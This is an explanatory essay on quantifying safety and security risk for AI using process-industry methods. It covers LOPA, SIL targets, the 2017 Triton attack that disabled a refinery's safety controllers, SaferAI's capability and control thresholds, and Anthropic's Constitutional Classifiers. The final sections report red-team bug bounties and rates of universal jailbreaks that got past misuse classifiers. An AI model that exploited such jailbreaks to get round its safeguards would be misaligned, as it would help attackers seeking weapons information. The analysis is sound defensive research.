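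Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the entry more narrowly. It appears under "fault correction", and they take it to mean a control system that uses AI to reconfigure itself after something breaks. They treat a system that uses AI for its normal function as a different case. The narrow reading fits the text better, but it does not help engineers much, because the standard has no suitable list of techniques for AI used in normal operation.

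ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, offers a way to sort the cases. One scale covers how the AI affects safety. The examples here are invented ones for the petrol depot:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety function | Watches the tank by camera and closes the valve |
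| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions | Warns that a sensor may be failing |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the system | Helps to write or check the shutdown program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | Schedules deliveries, which changes how often the tank gets too full |
| D | Separate, with no effect on safety | Prepares invoices |

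The other scale sorts the technology by how well engineers can assess it. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They cover only part of what is needed for Class II, so engineers have to add other methods. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III. One product can contain technology from several classes. For example, the code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

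TR 5469 identifies no way to reduce risk sufficiently with a Class III component at any usage level except D. Except at level D, it also assumes that the AI stops learning before it enters service, because a system that keeps learning becomes different from the version that people tested. The document gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have since begun work on a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements.

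Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned component's errors as random failures and reserving part of the failure budget for them. At SIL 1, where the whole function may have a PFD of up to 0.1, they suggest allowing 0.05 for hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm.

Their example is a program that sorts objects into two groups, "left" and "right", using one measurement. The measurements in each group follow a bell curve, and the program learns the centre and width of each curve from a sample. It then uses a cut-off to sort each new object. Some "left" objects will lie beyond the cut-off, so the program will label them "right". If that mistake is dangerous, its probability, α, counts against the budget.

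The program has only estimates of the two curves, so Braband and Schäbe calculate α with pessimistic values for the centre and width. They write γ for the chance that a true value is worse than the pessimistic one, and count it once for each of the two:

0.05 = α + 2γ, for example 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

This makes the uncertainty from learning visible in the safety calculation. But it depends on knowing that the measurements follow bell curves, which is why Braband and Schäbe call the example academic. They pose a slightly harder problem as a research challenge, with points on a plane and no known model, and ask what assumptions would allow a safety argument for it.

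Black-box testing of the component would avoid the need for a model. Demonstrating a PFD of 0.05 at 99% confidence takes only 90 failure-free tests. A classifier that errs on 2.5% of inputs meets that target but would pass all 90 tests only about one time in ten, so a tester could run more tests and count the errors instead. The tests would still have to be a random sample of real conditions.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that this is rarely possible for images. People usually build test sets by choosing categories and collecting pictures for each one, often from web searches. A larger set built the same way has the same bias, so it makes the error estimate more precise but not more accurate. The paper cites image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had built those sets by the original method.

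One exception would be a hospital that tested a system on every X-ray it took in a year. The result would be a fair guide to the next year there if the hospital's patients and equipment stayed much the same, though it might not hold at another hospital. This is close to the situation at Sizewell B, where engineers could describe the demands in advance.

Frequent use makes the target harder to reach. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. Lohn calculates that a classifier would need an accuracy of 99.999997% on these pictures to make one error in 1,000 hours, which would satisfy only the lowest aviation level with a numerical target. The best image classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than one picture in 100. A practical design therefore has to tolerate individual errors, for instance by requiring the same result from several pictures, but consecutive pictures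 of the same scene are likely to produce the same error.

Braband and Schäbe's practical solution is to put a simple conventional system with the required SIL beside the AI, where it checks every dangerous decision and blocks any that break its rules. This works when someone can write the rule down, as with a maximum petrol level. If the AI has to tell a child on a railway line from a plastic bag in a camera image, the simple system would need a rule for recognising a child, and the engineers used AI because they couldn't write one.

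## The 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant's safety system

LOPA assumes that safeguards fail by accident. In 2017, intruders took control of safety equipment at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast.

### Two unexplained shutdowns

On a Saturday in June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of the complex, although everything seemed to be working normally. Specialists from Schneider Electric, the controller's French manufacturer, tested it on site and took it back to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. E&E News reconstructed these events from interviews and unpublished documents.

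At 7.43 pm on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. The engineers in the control room again saw nothing wrong. This time investigators found malicious software, now known as Triton or Trisis, on at least six safety controllers. The plant stayed shut for more than a week.

The attackers designed the software to stop the safety system from protecting the refinery while it appeared to work normally, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. A fault in the software triggered shutdowns instead. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian spy agency behind cyber incidents* explains that without the fault, the attack could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas. Britain's reasons for imposing sanctions, reprinted in the Isle of Man Government's *Financial Sanctions* (2022),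 cite evidence that the attackers shut the plant down by accident. The attack's discovery is therefore poor evidence that the plant could have detected a more careful one.

In October 2018 the security company FireEye linked the attack to a state research institute in Moscow, though it had no direct evidence of who wrote the software. The United States imposed sanctions on the institute in October 2020 (CNN, 2020). In March 2022 the United States unsealed an indictment of one of the institute's employees, and Britain imposed its own sanctions. The Justice Department notes that an indictment is only an allegation. The indictment does not name the refinery, but Hart Energy reports that others had already identified it as Petro Rabigh.

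### Why the two probabilities no longer multiply

LOPA can multiply the frequency of demands by the PFD only because the demand and the failure have separate causes. If the petrol depot's shutdown function has a PFD of 0.0018, it will fail on about one accidental demand in 550. But an attacker can try to disable the function before causing the demand, and if that works, the function will fail whatever its PFD.

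The intruders at Petro Rabigh may have been nearly able to do both. They also sought to disrupt the control system that runs the plant from day to day, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War*. According to an article that InfoSec News circulated, the intruders could have used other software to make the plant's equipment malfunction while the safety system was disabled.

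Deliberate attacks therefore need a separate term in the calculation:

frequency of harm = (frequency of accidental demands × PFD) + frequency of successful attacks

Both terms still need their conditional modifiers, but an attacker can influence those too. At the depot, an attacker can wait for a windless night. Suppose an attacker overfills the tank once in 10,000 years. The patrolling worker is in range half the time, so attacks cause 0.00005 deaths a year, five times the depot's whole target.

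| Shutdown function | Deaths per year from accidents | Deaths per year from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFD of 0.0018 (SIL 2) | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |
| PFD of 0.00018 (SIL 3) | 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.000051 |

Making the function ten times more reliable reduces the total by only 15%. Companies claim that their safety systems reduce risk by a factor of up to 1,000. Siemens, which sells control and safety equipment, warns that cyber threats could undermine that reduction.

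An attacker doesn't have to cause the demand. If someone disabled the depot's safety function for two months, roughly the gap between the two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh, there would be about a 2% chance of an ordinary demand in that time, with nothing to stop the overflow.

### Why past failures are a poor guide

The attackers at Petro Rabigh targeted the logic units. In the depot's simplest shutdown function, the logic unit contributes less than any other part to the probability of failure on demand (PFD). No one could have predicted the attackers' choice from hardware failure rates.

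A record of past attacks would not have helped much either. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) describes Triton as the first reported cyber-attack on a safety system. Suppose an analyst in early 2017 had records from 1,000 plants, each covering ten years without such an attack. The formula for a failure-free record would have put the rate below one attack per plant in about 8,300 years, at 70% confidence. But the formula assumes a steady rate, and attackers can start whenever they have a reason and the means.

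Attackers can also learn from earlier attacks. After the August attack, the intruders regained access to one of the plant's file servers to find out how the plant had responded, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The US indictment alleges that in 2018 they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into their owner's computers.

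Defenders also change the attack rate. Schneider Electric fixed the weakness in a new version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that some plants still used older versions. A single attack rate for all controllers of this type would therefore combine vulnerable and fixed versions.

### What IEC 61511 requires

The process industry had begun to address deliberate attacks before Triton came to light in 2017. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires companies to assess the security risks to a safety system and to design it to withstand them.

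InstMC, Britain's professional body for measurement and control engineers, lists what the assessment must cover:

- the devices in question and the threats to them
- the possible consequences and how likely they are
- threats at every stage of the system's life, from design onwards
- any further risk reduction the system needs
- the measures that will reduce or remove the threats

exida's *How Secure Is Your Safety Instrumented System* explains that the devices include anything connected to the safety system, such as the ordinary control system, and that the threats include intentional attacks on hardware and programs.

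The standard gives much less help with how to do the assessment, as Control Global's *Secure the SIS* also points out. The standard refers readers to three other documents, but Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, count 479 pages in them and find no concise guidance. The hardest item on the list is the likelihood of an attack.

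### Estimating how often attackers will succeed

One approach is to treat an attack as another initiating event and security measures as protection layers. An analyst at the depot might guess that a capable group will try to break in once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The analyst might then assume that the firewall stops nine in ten attempts, that monitoring catches nine in ten of the rest, and that one in ten of the remaining intruders knows how to cause an overflow. Multiplying the four factors of 0.1 gives 0.0001 successful attacks a year, the rate used in the table above.

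The objection is that all four numbers are guesses. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be anywhere from one successful attack in about 120 years to one in 810,000. Even this range holds only if the measures fail independently. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an industry overview of security standards, warns that a single vulnerability can compromise several layers. E&E News reported that the attackers at Petro Rabigh got around some of the measures that staff introduced after discovering the intrusion.

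The frequency of attempts is especially hard to estimate because it depends on what people outside the plant decide to do. People at Petro Rabigh first suspected Iran, a long-standing rival of Saudi Arabia. Relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving at the time, and a political analyst in Moscow told E&E News that an attack ordered by the Kremlin looked "quite strange". In 2016, an analyst could reasonably have put the risk of an attack from Russia close to zero.

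Still, leaving attacks out of a LOPA amounts to giving them a frequency of zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. Rough likelihoods can help a company decide which scenarios to deal with first, but they are far too uncertain to set a required PFD.

The calculation is more useful when worked backwards from the depot's target of 0.00001 deaths a year. For attacks alone to stay within that target, they would have to succeed less than once in 50,000 years. No available evidence could show that successful attacks are that rare, so the depot has good reason to change the design instead of refining the estimate.

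### Safeguards without a computer

Designers can favour safeguards that no computer attack can reach. The heated vessel could have a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the pressure inside is high enough to lift it, even if an attacker controls every computer on the site.

Suppose an attacker disables the vessel's shutdown function and raises the pressure once in 100 years. Without a relief valve, this causes 0.01 deaths a year, 50 times the tolerable frequency of 0.0002. A relief valve that fails one time in a hundred reduces this to 0.0001, within the limit. The attack frequency can again be multiplied by the valve's failure probability because the valve fails from wear and dirt, which are unrelated to the attack. The company still has to guess how often attacks will succeed, but the valve leaves much more room for error.

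A team can find where such safeguards matter most by looking for scenarios in which an intruder could use a computer to cause the initiating event and disable every layer. Kenexis recommends a method called Security PHA Review as a practical way to meet the new requirements in IEC 61511. A PHA, or process hazard analysis, is a study of what could go wrong at a plant.

Mechanical safeguards have limits. Engineers size a relief valve for the pressure surges they expect, but an attacker might combine faults in a way they had not considered. Someone on the site could also tamper with the valve by hand. Some hazards have no suitable mechanical safeguard. Where one exists, it can protect against programming mistakes as well as attacks. The secondary protection system at Sizewell B, for example, has no software to infect.

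### Security levels based on the attacker

IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, has four security levels. Each describes the kind of attacker a system should be able to resist:

| Security level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
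| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

A company first groups equipment that needs similar protection into zones and does a risk assessment. It uses the results to set a target level for each zone, then buys equipment capable of meeting that level. After installation, it checks which level the system has achieved.

The standard's Part 3-3, which IEC (2013) published four years before the attack, lists the minimum requirements for each level. They fall into seven areas, including checking users' identities, limiting what users can do and responding to security events. An assessor uses the requirements as a checklist. If one component lacks a required feature, the company can make up for it with a measure elsewhere in the system.

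Security levels resemble safety integrity levels, but PLCnext's *Security levels*, which compares the two scales, describes the security level as qualitative. Unlike SIL 3, security level 3 has no numerical limit, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. It is closer to the systematic capability rating in IEC 61508.

Like that rating, a security level doesn't show that the product will work. A plant can meet every requirement for level 4 and still have a weakness that nobody thought to list. The level also depends on which attacker the company decides to prepare for. A Schneider Electric executive said the group behind Triton had sophisticated skills and "unlimited resources", which fits level 4. But the risk assessment standard, Part 3-2, lets each company choose its method, and before 2017 few managers at Petro Rabigh could have had much reason to expect such a group.

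An assessor using this approach can check whether a system verifies users' identities or restricts the flow of data without knowing how often anyone will attack it. Some engineers would also link the two scales, letting a company claim a particular SIL only if the function's security level was high enough. That would stop a company from relying on a low PFD for a poorly protected system, but it wouldn't give the probability that an attack succeeds.

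Industry sets separate targets for accidents and attacks. The OPC Foundation's *Security policy*, part of a safety specification for exchanging data between industrial machines, leaves out security requirements and calls for a separate threat analysis under IEC 62443. A shutdown function can therefore have a PFD target for accidental failures and a security level for deliberate attacks. People who try to misuse an AI model attack its safeguards on purpose, so a security level based on the attacker's skills and resources is a closer model for those safeguards than a PFD target.

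## The proposal to pair AI capability thresholds with control thresholds

Some researchers nevertheless want to derive a numerical target for AI safeguards from a tolerable level of harm, as process plants do. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, proposed this in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, February 2025).

### Three limits that depend on each other

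A developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over some period, such as a 1% annual chance of losses above a given sum. If the developer can't quantify the severity, it can describe a scenario instead. One example in the paper is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The developer then builds a risk model, which traces step by step how a capability could lead to harm, and uses it to turn the risk tolerance into pairs of KRI and KCI thresholds. If an AI model reaches a KRI threshold and its safeguards can't meet the paired KCI threshold, development stops until they can.

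Campos and colleagues link the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold so that setting any two determines the third. The obvious use is to set the tolerance and the capability level, then work out the safeguards needed. But few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer may have to take the safeguards as given and limit the model's capabilities. Anyone who knows the capabilities and the safeguards can also work out how much risk the developer has accepted, even if it never stated a tolerance.

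KCIs can measure several kinds of safeguard. For containment, which keeps people from stealing the model, the KCI may be a security level. For safeguards on a model in use, it could be the number of conversations a month in which someone gets round the model's restrictions. Very capable models would also need positive evidence that they won't cause harm themselves, and the paper notes that in early 2025 no method gave strong evidence of this.

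The paper gives one fictional example of a complete pair. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The paper says "below $500M" but presumably means losses above that sum, since a limit on small losses alone would make little sense.) The paper acknowledges in a footnote that such links between capability and risk remain hard to establish with current practices. It goes further in its conclusion, stating that current methods are insufficient to demonstrate rigorously that a KCI threshold keeps risk within the tolerance.

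The scheme has since become a standard for judging companies' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that providers should define the most risk they will accept and express it through KRIs and KCIs.

### The framework in LOPA terms

Campos and colleagues compare AI with aviation and nuclear power and do not mention safety integrity levels. The parallel with LOPA is still close:

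| LOPA | SaferAI's framework |
|---|---|
| Tolerable frequency | Risk tolerance |
| Frequency of initiating events | Number of attackers × attempts by each per year |
| Conditional modifiers | Chance that each step of an attack succeeds |
| Frequency of harm without the safety function | KRI threshold, once a risk model has converted it to events per year |
| Required PFD | KCI threshold |

The fourth row obscures most of the difficulty, because a test score is not a frequency and developers need a risk model to convert it into one. The risk model is therefore a fourth part of the relationship, and two developers with the same tolerance and the same test score will get different KCI thresholds if their risk models differ.

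The KCI in the fictional example, security level 3, isn't a probability either. It comes from a scale that describes which attackers would find it hard to steal the model. The scale resembles the security levels for industrial control systems, which also have no failure rates attached. To check whether level 3 is enough, someone would have to estimate how often attackers get past it.

### Working out a control target

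Suppose a developer tolerates 0.01 cyberattacks a year that each cause at least $500 million in damage, which is about a 1% chance of such an attack in any one year. Using its risk model, the developer estimates 0.2 of these attacks a year for an AI model that has just reached the KRI threshold and has no safeguards. Dividing 0.01 by 0.2 gives 0.05, so the safeguards may fail to prevent at most 5% of the attacks. If the estimate without safeguards were one attack a year, the safeguards could fail at most 1% of the time.

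Both frequencies have to include only the increase that the AI model causes. Criminals also attack companies without using AI, and they can still do so if a model refuses to help. If there would be 0.3 attacks a year with the model and 0.1 without it, the calculation uses only the difference, 0.2. The petrol depot calculation needs no subtraction because nothing else can make the tank overflow.

Thresholds create a problem that a LOPA doesn't have, since each safety function in a LOPA gets its own required PFD. Suppose the developer sets two KRI thresholds, at 0.2 and 1 events a year, and requires the 5% and 1% failure rates once a model reaches them. A model just short of the second threshold would cause nearly one event a year without safeguards and nearly 0.05 with safeguards that fail 5% of the time, which is almost five times the tolerance. The developer wouldn't require any safeguards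 for a model just short of the first threshold, which could therefore cause nearly 20 times the tolerated number of events.

The developer can fix this by calculating each KCI threshold from the frequency at the next higher KRI threshold. Models between the two thresholds would then need the 1% failure rate, and the first threshold would have to be set where a model without safeguards causes 0.01 events a year. People who calibrate risk graphs similarly assume the worst value in each category.

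The tolerance may also have to cover more than one kind of harm. Campos and colleagues compare it to a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities according to each capability's benefits and the company's priorities. If the developer splits the 0.01 equally among five kinds of harm, each gets 0.002, and the safeguards in the first calculation may fail at most 1% of the time instead of 5%.

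Campos and colleagues also want the KCI to summarise the combined effect of several safeguards in a single number. In a LOPA, that number would be the product of the layers' PFDs, but multiplying doesn't work for AI safeguards that protect different routes to the same harm, as some do. Filters on a company's service don't stop someone who has a stolen copy of the model. If the filters fail 5% of the time, attacks through the service are enough to reach the tolerance of 0.01. A 5% chance that the attackers already have a stolen copy would nearly double the total.

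### Where the frequency would come from

SaferAI has since tried to estimate such frequencies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the risk from an attack into four factors:

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts by each per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The first three factors give the frequency of successful attacks. Analysts estimate the chance of success by breaking the attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Every step must succeed, so they multiply together each step's probability of success given that the previous step worked.

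Small disagreements about the steps become large ones about the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups each try an attack four times a year, and that the attack has five steps. Without AI each step works one time in ten, so there are only 0.002 successes a year, few enough to ignore. Three experts then estimate how often a step would work with the help of a particular AI model:

| Chance of success at each step | Successful attacks a year without safeguards | Highest tolerable failure rate of safeguards | Equivalent band |
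|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2 | 5% | SIL 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.5% | SIL 2 |
| 63% | 20 | 0.05% | SIL 3 |

The highest estimate for each step is only two and a half times the lowest, but over five steps the difference compounds to a factor of about a hundred, which moves the requirement by two safety integrity levels. The testing needed would also grow about a hundredfold, to some 9,200 failure-free tests at 99% confidence, if the arithmetic for reactor software applied to AI safeguards at all. These figures assume the experts agree on the number of groups and how often they try, both of which AI could also change.

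In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They first estimated the risk without AI from threat reports and past cases. They then linked the factors to two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. A typical question was how likely a certain kind of attacker would be to complete a certain step with an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

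For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the team asked human experts these questions. It approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers online and estimated again. Each person made 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, puts the cost of one scenario at $10,000 and the time required at eight weeks.

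For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The team then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and combined them into a distribution of annual damage for each scenario.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated damage. The size of the increase depended heavily on who was estimating.

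### How wide the estimates are

On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. A developer who switched from one group's estimates to the other's could therefore change the required failure rate by a whole SIL band.

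The human experts also disagreed with one another. Their combined distribution is so skewed that its mean lies above the middle half of the values. If the distribution were lognormal, a common choice for skewed quantities, the middle 90% of the values would span a factor of at least 85. The distribution is for damage, not the frequency of attacks, and it may not be lognormal, but it suggests that the hundredfold range in the table above is not exaggerated.

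Because the distribution is so skewed, the required safeguards depend on whether the developer divides the tolerance by the mean or the median. If the tolerance is an average number of events per year, the mean is the correct choice, but a few pessimistic estimates can largely determine it. The median is less sensitive to those estimates and would allow weaker safeguards.

Some of the results would make no sense as a basis for a control target. In two scenarios, including espionage by states, the estimated damage fell when attackers had AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's assessment that current tools would hinder a skilled attacker, and partly to its narrow ranges, which cut off the high values in the original estimates. The language model also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks, so a developer who followed those predictions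 would relax its safeguards as its models improved.

The experts' risk estimates also depended on the test, rising much faster with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, perhaps because the BountyBench tasks are harder and more realistic. Any single test also stops being useful as a KRI once models can solve every task, because they all get the same score. In the autumn of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 already solved 55% of Cybench, close to the 60% in the fictional example. SaferAI is working on adding other indicators, such as realistic hacking exercises and records of incidents.

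These models also don't fit the kind of tolerance that Campos and colleagues prefer. The models estimate average annual damage and how uncertain the experts are about that average, whereas a tolerance of "no more than a 1% chance of losing $500 million" concerns how bad a single year could be. Suppose experts are certain that an attack costing $10 billion has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that nothing else can go wrong. The average damage is $200 million a year, which is within a $500 million limit on the average, but the chance of losing more than $500 million is twice the tolerance. Murray and colleagues recognise that rare disasters need separate modelling.

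GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which John Halstead and Luca Righetti published in July 2026, comes closer to the required quantity. They asked experts for the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled when the experts assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available. If the chance without that capability were, hypothetically, 5%, the capability would add 10 percentage points. Tolerating 1 percentage point of added risk would then allow safeguards to fail about a tenth of the time. But the sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help. If the capability were already available elsewhere, one developer's safeguards would make little difference to the total risk.

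Cyberattacks are also the easier case because decades of incident records exist. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on biological weapons have no comparable database and must reason about attacks that have never happened. SaferAI has begun to apply its method to biological weapons too.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions, and SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents. The models hold defences constant as attackers improve and treat the risk factors as independent. The team also left out AI safeguards, reasoning that determined attackers can currently get round them. It suggests that a later version could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gains unrestricted access to the model. That chance would correspond to the PFD, so the present models estimate the equivalent of LOPA's frequency of harm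 without the safety function.

### Whether to ask about the steps or the total

A critic who commented on SaferAI's summary doubted that multiplying the estimates for each step was worthwhile, and suggested describing the AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking how much damage they expect. Those experts can allow for criminals rushing to copy a profitable attack, or for companies spending more on defence as losses mount. Multiplying separate estimates misses both effects. The critic added that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the steps, and that SaferAI's choice of model merely hides this disagreement.

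SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad one may be imagining quite different attacks. It cited older research in which breaking a question down gave better estimates, but acknowledged that the findings might not apply here. It would like to try both methods and use the broad estimates to calibrate the detailed ones, but has so far lacked the time and money.

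The critic probably has the better argument about accuracy, since attackers and defenders do respond to each other. But the detailed estimates let someone who doubts the result find the number responsible and replace it, as the reviews after Buncefield showed. Those reviewers usually had a more realistic failure rate to use, while someone who objects to an expert's 40% for one step of a cyberattack may only have another expert's 25%.

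SaferAI defends the use of imperfect numbers by citing nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly withdrew its support in 1979. Yet the study had found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the major failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such faults. This is a good reason to build risk models and learn from them, but a weaker reason to use one to set a control target, because a model can correctly identify the most dangerous step in an attack while its estimate of the total risk is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

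*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a larger effort to ask experts broad questions. The 272 experts surveyed judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if business continued as usual. Spread evenly over five years, 10% is about 2% a year, which is twice the probability in SaferAI's fictional tolerance, for losses 200 times as large. These figures suggest that the risks deserve attention, but they can't be used to set a KCI threshold because they aren't tied to what any particular AI model can do.

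### Who decides what is tolerable

The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic aircraft failures to one per billion flight hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. A British fuel depot chooses its own target but has to justify it to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance for AI too, through a democratically legitimate process. When they wrote, no developer had explicitly stated such a tolerance. In the meantime, they ask developers to publish one after consulting the public, and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

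Companies still make most of these decisions. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes companies as deciding both when a model has reached a threshold and which safeguards are sufficient. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry and elsewhere, who wanted a common standard for risk tiers. They preferred numerical tiers, with systematic qualitative methods where numerical tiers don't work.

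The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring a link between capabilities and safeguards. Providers can choose to sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, a signatory must describe and justify its criteria for accepting a risk, including a set of risk tiers. It must also outline the safeguards it would need on reaching each tier. If it finds the risk from a model unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

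CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and fixed in advance, so that a company can't loosen them when it wants to release a model. The tiers therefore work like key risk indicator (KRI) thresholds, and each is paired with planned safeguards. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, so one with a capable model and weak safeguards can make those safeguards count as sufficient by setting a high risk tolerance at the start.

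The criteria are also supposed to include a safety margin for uncertainty, according to Validaitor, a company that sells AI compliance services. METR, which evaluates AI models, includes such margins in its policy template for developers. In the example with five attack steps, a developer whose best estimate was 2 attacks a year could plan for 20 instead. It would then need safeguards that fail at most 0.05% of the time, rather than 0.5%. A margin that large could be very expensive, and the developer both pays for it and decides its size.

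The 272 experts in the survey judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for addressing the risks. No single developer can control the total risk to the public. If ten developers each kept to a tolerance of 0.01 harmful events a year, the public would face 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. HSE has the same difficulty with sites with many petrol tanks, but there one company owns all the tanks and one regulator can ask it for the total risk.

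## A misuse classifier assessed as a protection layer

In the cyberattack example, the developer could stay within its tolerance only if safeguards failed on at most 5% of attacks. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers safeguard, so we can examine what PFD those tests support.

A classifier here is an AI component that checks a conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a field. Someone without training would need many reliable answers to build a weapon, so a universal jailbreak is much more dangerous than one leaked answer.

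### The published tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the model's answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

For two months, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and gave them ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

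Anthropic tested a later, much more practical version of the classifiers with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time on a Claude model without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got an answer to at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four people got answers to all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

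*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems, starting with a version of the 2025 design. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost (first system = 100) |
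|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The probe in the last system checks the model's internal activity and uses very little compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a model. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the system, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak when the paper appeared in January 2026.

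The differences in the fourth column are weak evidence that some systems are more vulnerable than others. If the last system were exactly as vulnerable as the third, there would be about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even at the first system's rate, the chance would be 12%. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems.

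### What counts as a demand

A demand on a petrol tank's shutdown function occurs whenever the level gets too high. For an AI safeguard, a demand could be one prompt, one person's whole effort or one catastrophic project. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that an assessor has to decide where a task begins and ends, because one task may take several exchanges.

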